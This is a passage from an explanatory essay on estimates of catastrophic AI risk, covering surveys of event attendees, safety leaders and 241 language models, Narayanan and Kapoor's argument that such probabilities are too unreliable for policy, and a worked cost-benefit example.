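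The starting median of 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers, is the clearest evidence of self-selection. These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with "everyone dies" in the title. The question also assumed that companies would go largely unimpeded, which may have raised the answers.

### Safety leaders

The same problem affects a survey of people who lead the effort to prevent catastrophe. In February 2026, before a summit on existential security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people put the risk at 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, so the figures cover all threats, though most of those who commented wrote about AI.

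Several added that they weren't thinking mainly of extinction. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if no present-day humans were left.

The leaders agreed more about what to work on. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to take over, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average they leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about changes to the existing balance of work, of which misaligned AI already receives a large share, so this doesn't show that they had stopped fearing it. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 mostly wanted more work on misalignment too.

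One attendee objected that the results partly reflected the organisers' choice of guests and reading. He said they had invited people who broadly shared a set of ideas, recommended essays by prominent members of the group that called for more attention to human takeovers, and then polled the guests and reported a consensus among leaders. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. They accepted that the guests came disproportionately from one part of the field. Others pointed out that the absence of the critics furthest from its consensus, such as campaigners for a pause, would matter most.

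The Delphi study of AI risks also recognised that this kind of selection is hard to avoid. Somebody who concludes that the risk is negligible is unlikely to spend their career on it, let alone lead an organisation that fights it. A median of 25% therefore measures the level of concern among people who are already worried. It would be stronger evidence if these people had formed their estimates before choosing their careers, or if an equally well-informed group had studied the question for other reasons.

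### 241 language models

Kauk's prompt asking the 241 language models about causes of catastrophe also included the general version of Grace's question, word for word. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Their answers varied far less than the human researchers' had.

This agreement is very weak evidence because the models' answers are not independent. Developers train models on much the same text, including the published surveys and many articles about them, and then train the models to give measured answers. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. We might also expect an answer of 10% from a system trained on text that reports a median of 5%, a mean of 16% and Toby Ord's one in ten.

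Two of the findings fit the idea of an echo less well. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher probabilities, with the typical estimate rising from 7% among the cheapest models to about 13% among the most expensive. And when models reasoned for longer, their best guess stayed the same but their worst-case estimate rose. Better models may understand something about their own abilities that weaker ones don't. But they may instead have absorbed more of what worried people write, and newer models gave no higher estimates than older ones, although they are generally more capable. Kauk suggests removing the published estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answer changes.

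Someone who asks several chatbots for the probability of doom will get answers of around 10% from nearly all of them and may mistakenly conclude that the experts agree.

### Too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these numbers. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability and argue that all of them fail for AI.

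The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of thousands of other drivers. For AI, there is no agreed reference class, or set of similar cases, and the choice of one determines the estimate. The risk looks tiny if we compare AI with earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, but high if we compare it with the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has gone badly for less intelligent ones.

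A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, although none has struck in recorded history, because they know how many there are and how they move. Nobody has a theory of that kind for AI. Carlsmith's six premises divide the question into parts, but people still have to estimate the probability of each one by judgement.

The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record, but superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where the outcome was fairly uncertain and the answer arrived within a year or two. On very unlikely events, good and bad forecasters get almost the same scores. If one forecaster gives each of fifty unrelated disasters a 1% chance, a second gives each a 0.01% chance, and none of them happens, the evidence favours the second by a factor of only about 1.6, even though their estimates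 were a hundred times lower. It would take about 300 disasters that failed to happen to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. Using such a record to judge forecasts about AI also assumes that skill at predicting other disasters carries over.

Grace gives the standard reply that there is no alternative to guessing. Any decision about whether to speed up a technology or regulate it depends on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be, so a government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one.

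A simple case shows how. A minister is considering a safety rule that would cost $1 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe, and values the damage from that catastrophe at $10 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if

0.5 × P(catastrophe) × $10 trillion > $1 billion

which is true whenever the probability is above 0.02%. If the minister rejects the rule as too expensive, they are treating the risk as smaller than that, whatever they say about the impossibility of measuring it. They might instead doubt that the rule would halve the risk, but that is an estimate too. Writing the numbers down at least lets other people argue with them.

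Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still object that a figure such as 5% can make a guess seem like the result of a scientific method. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of possible risks. This is good advice for safety testing and research budgets, which look worthwhile even if the risk is only 1%. It is little help with a halt of several decades, because a government can't decide on one without asking how large the risk is.

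The surveys are also reliable evidence of what AI researchers believe, even if their forecasts turn out to be wrong. Thousands of researchers have answered, and half of them put the risk at 5% or more. This contradicts a claim people used to make, that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. Grace notes that if the claim were true, it would be a good reason for the public to relax.

Researchers can also ask people to compare the risk with what they would accept, without asking for a number. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, did this in a 2026 survey of national security practitioners, reported in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Of those who answered, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was already at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. This is closer to what a policymaker needs to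 know than a probability estimate alone, but it shows neither how large respondents think the risk is nor how much they would tolerate. A person who would tolerate a 1% risk and sees 2% gives the same answer as a person who would tolerate 30% and sees 40%. If new evidence halved both people's estimates of the risk, the first would be exactly at their limit and the second well below theirs.
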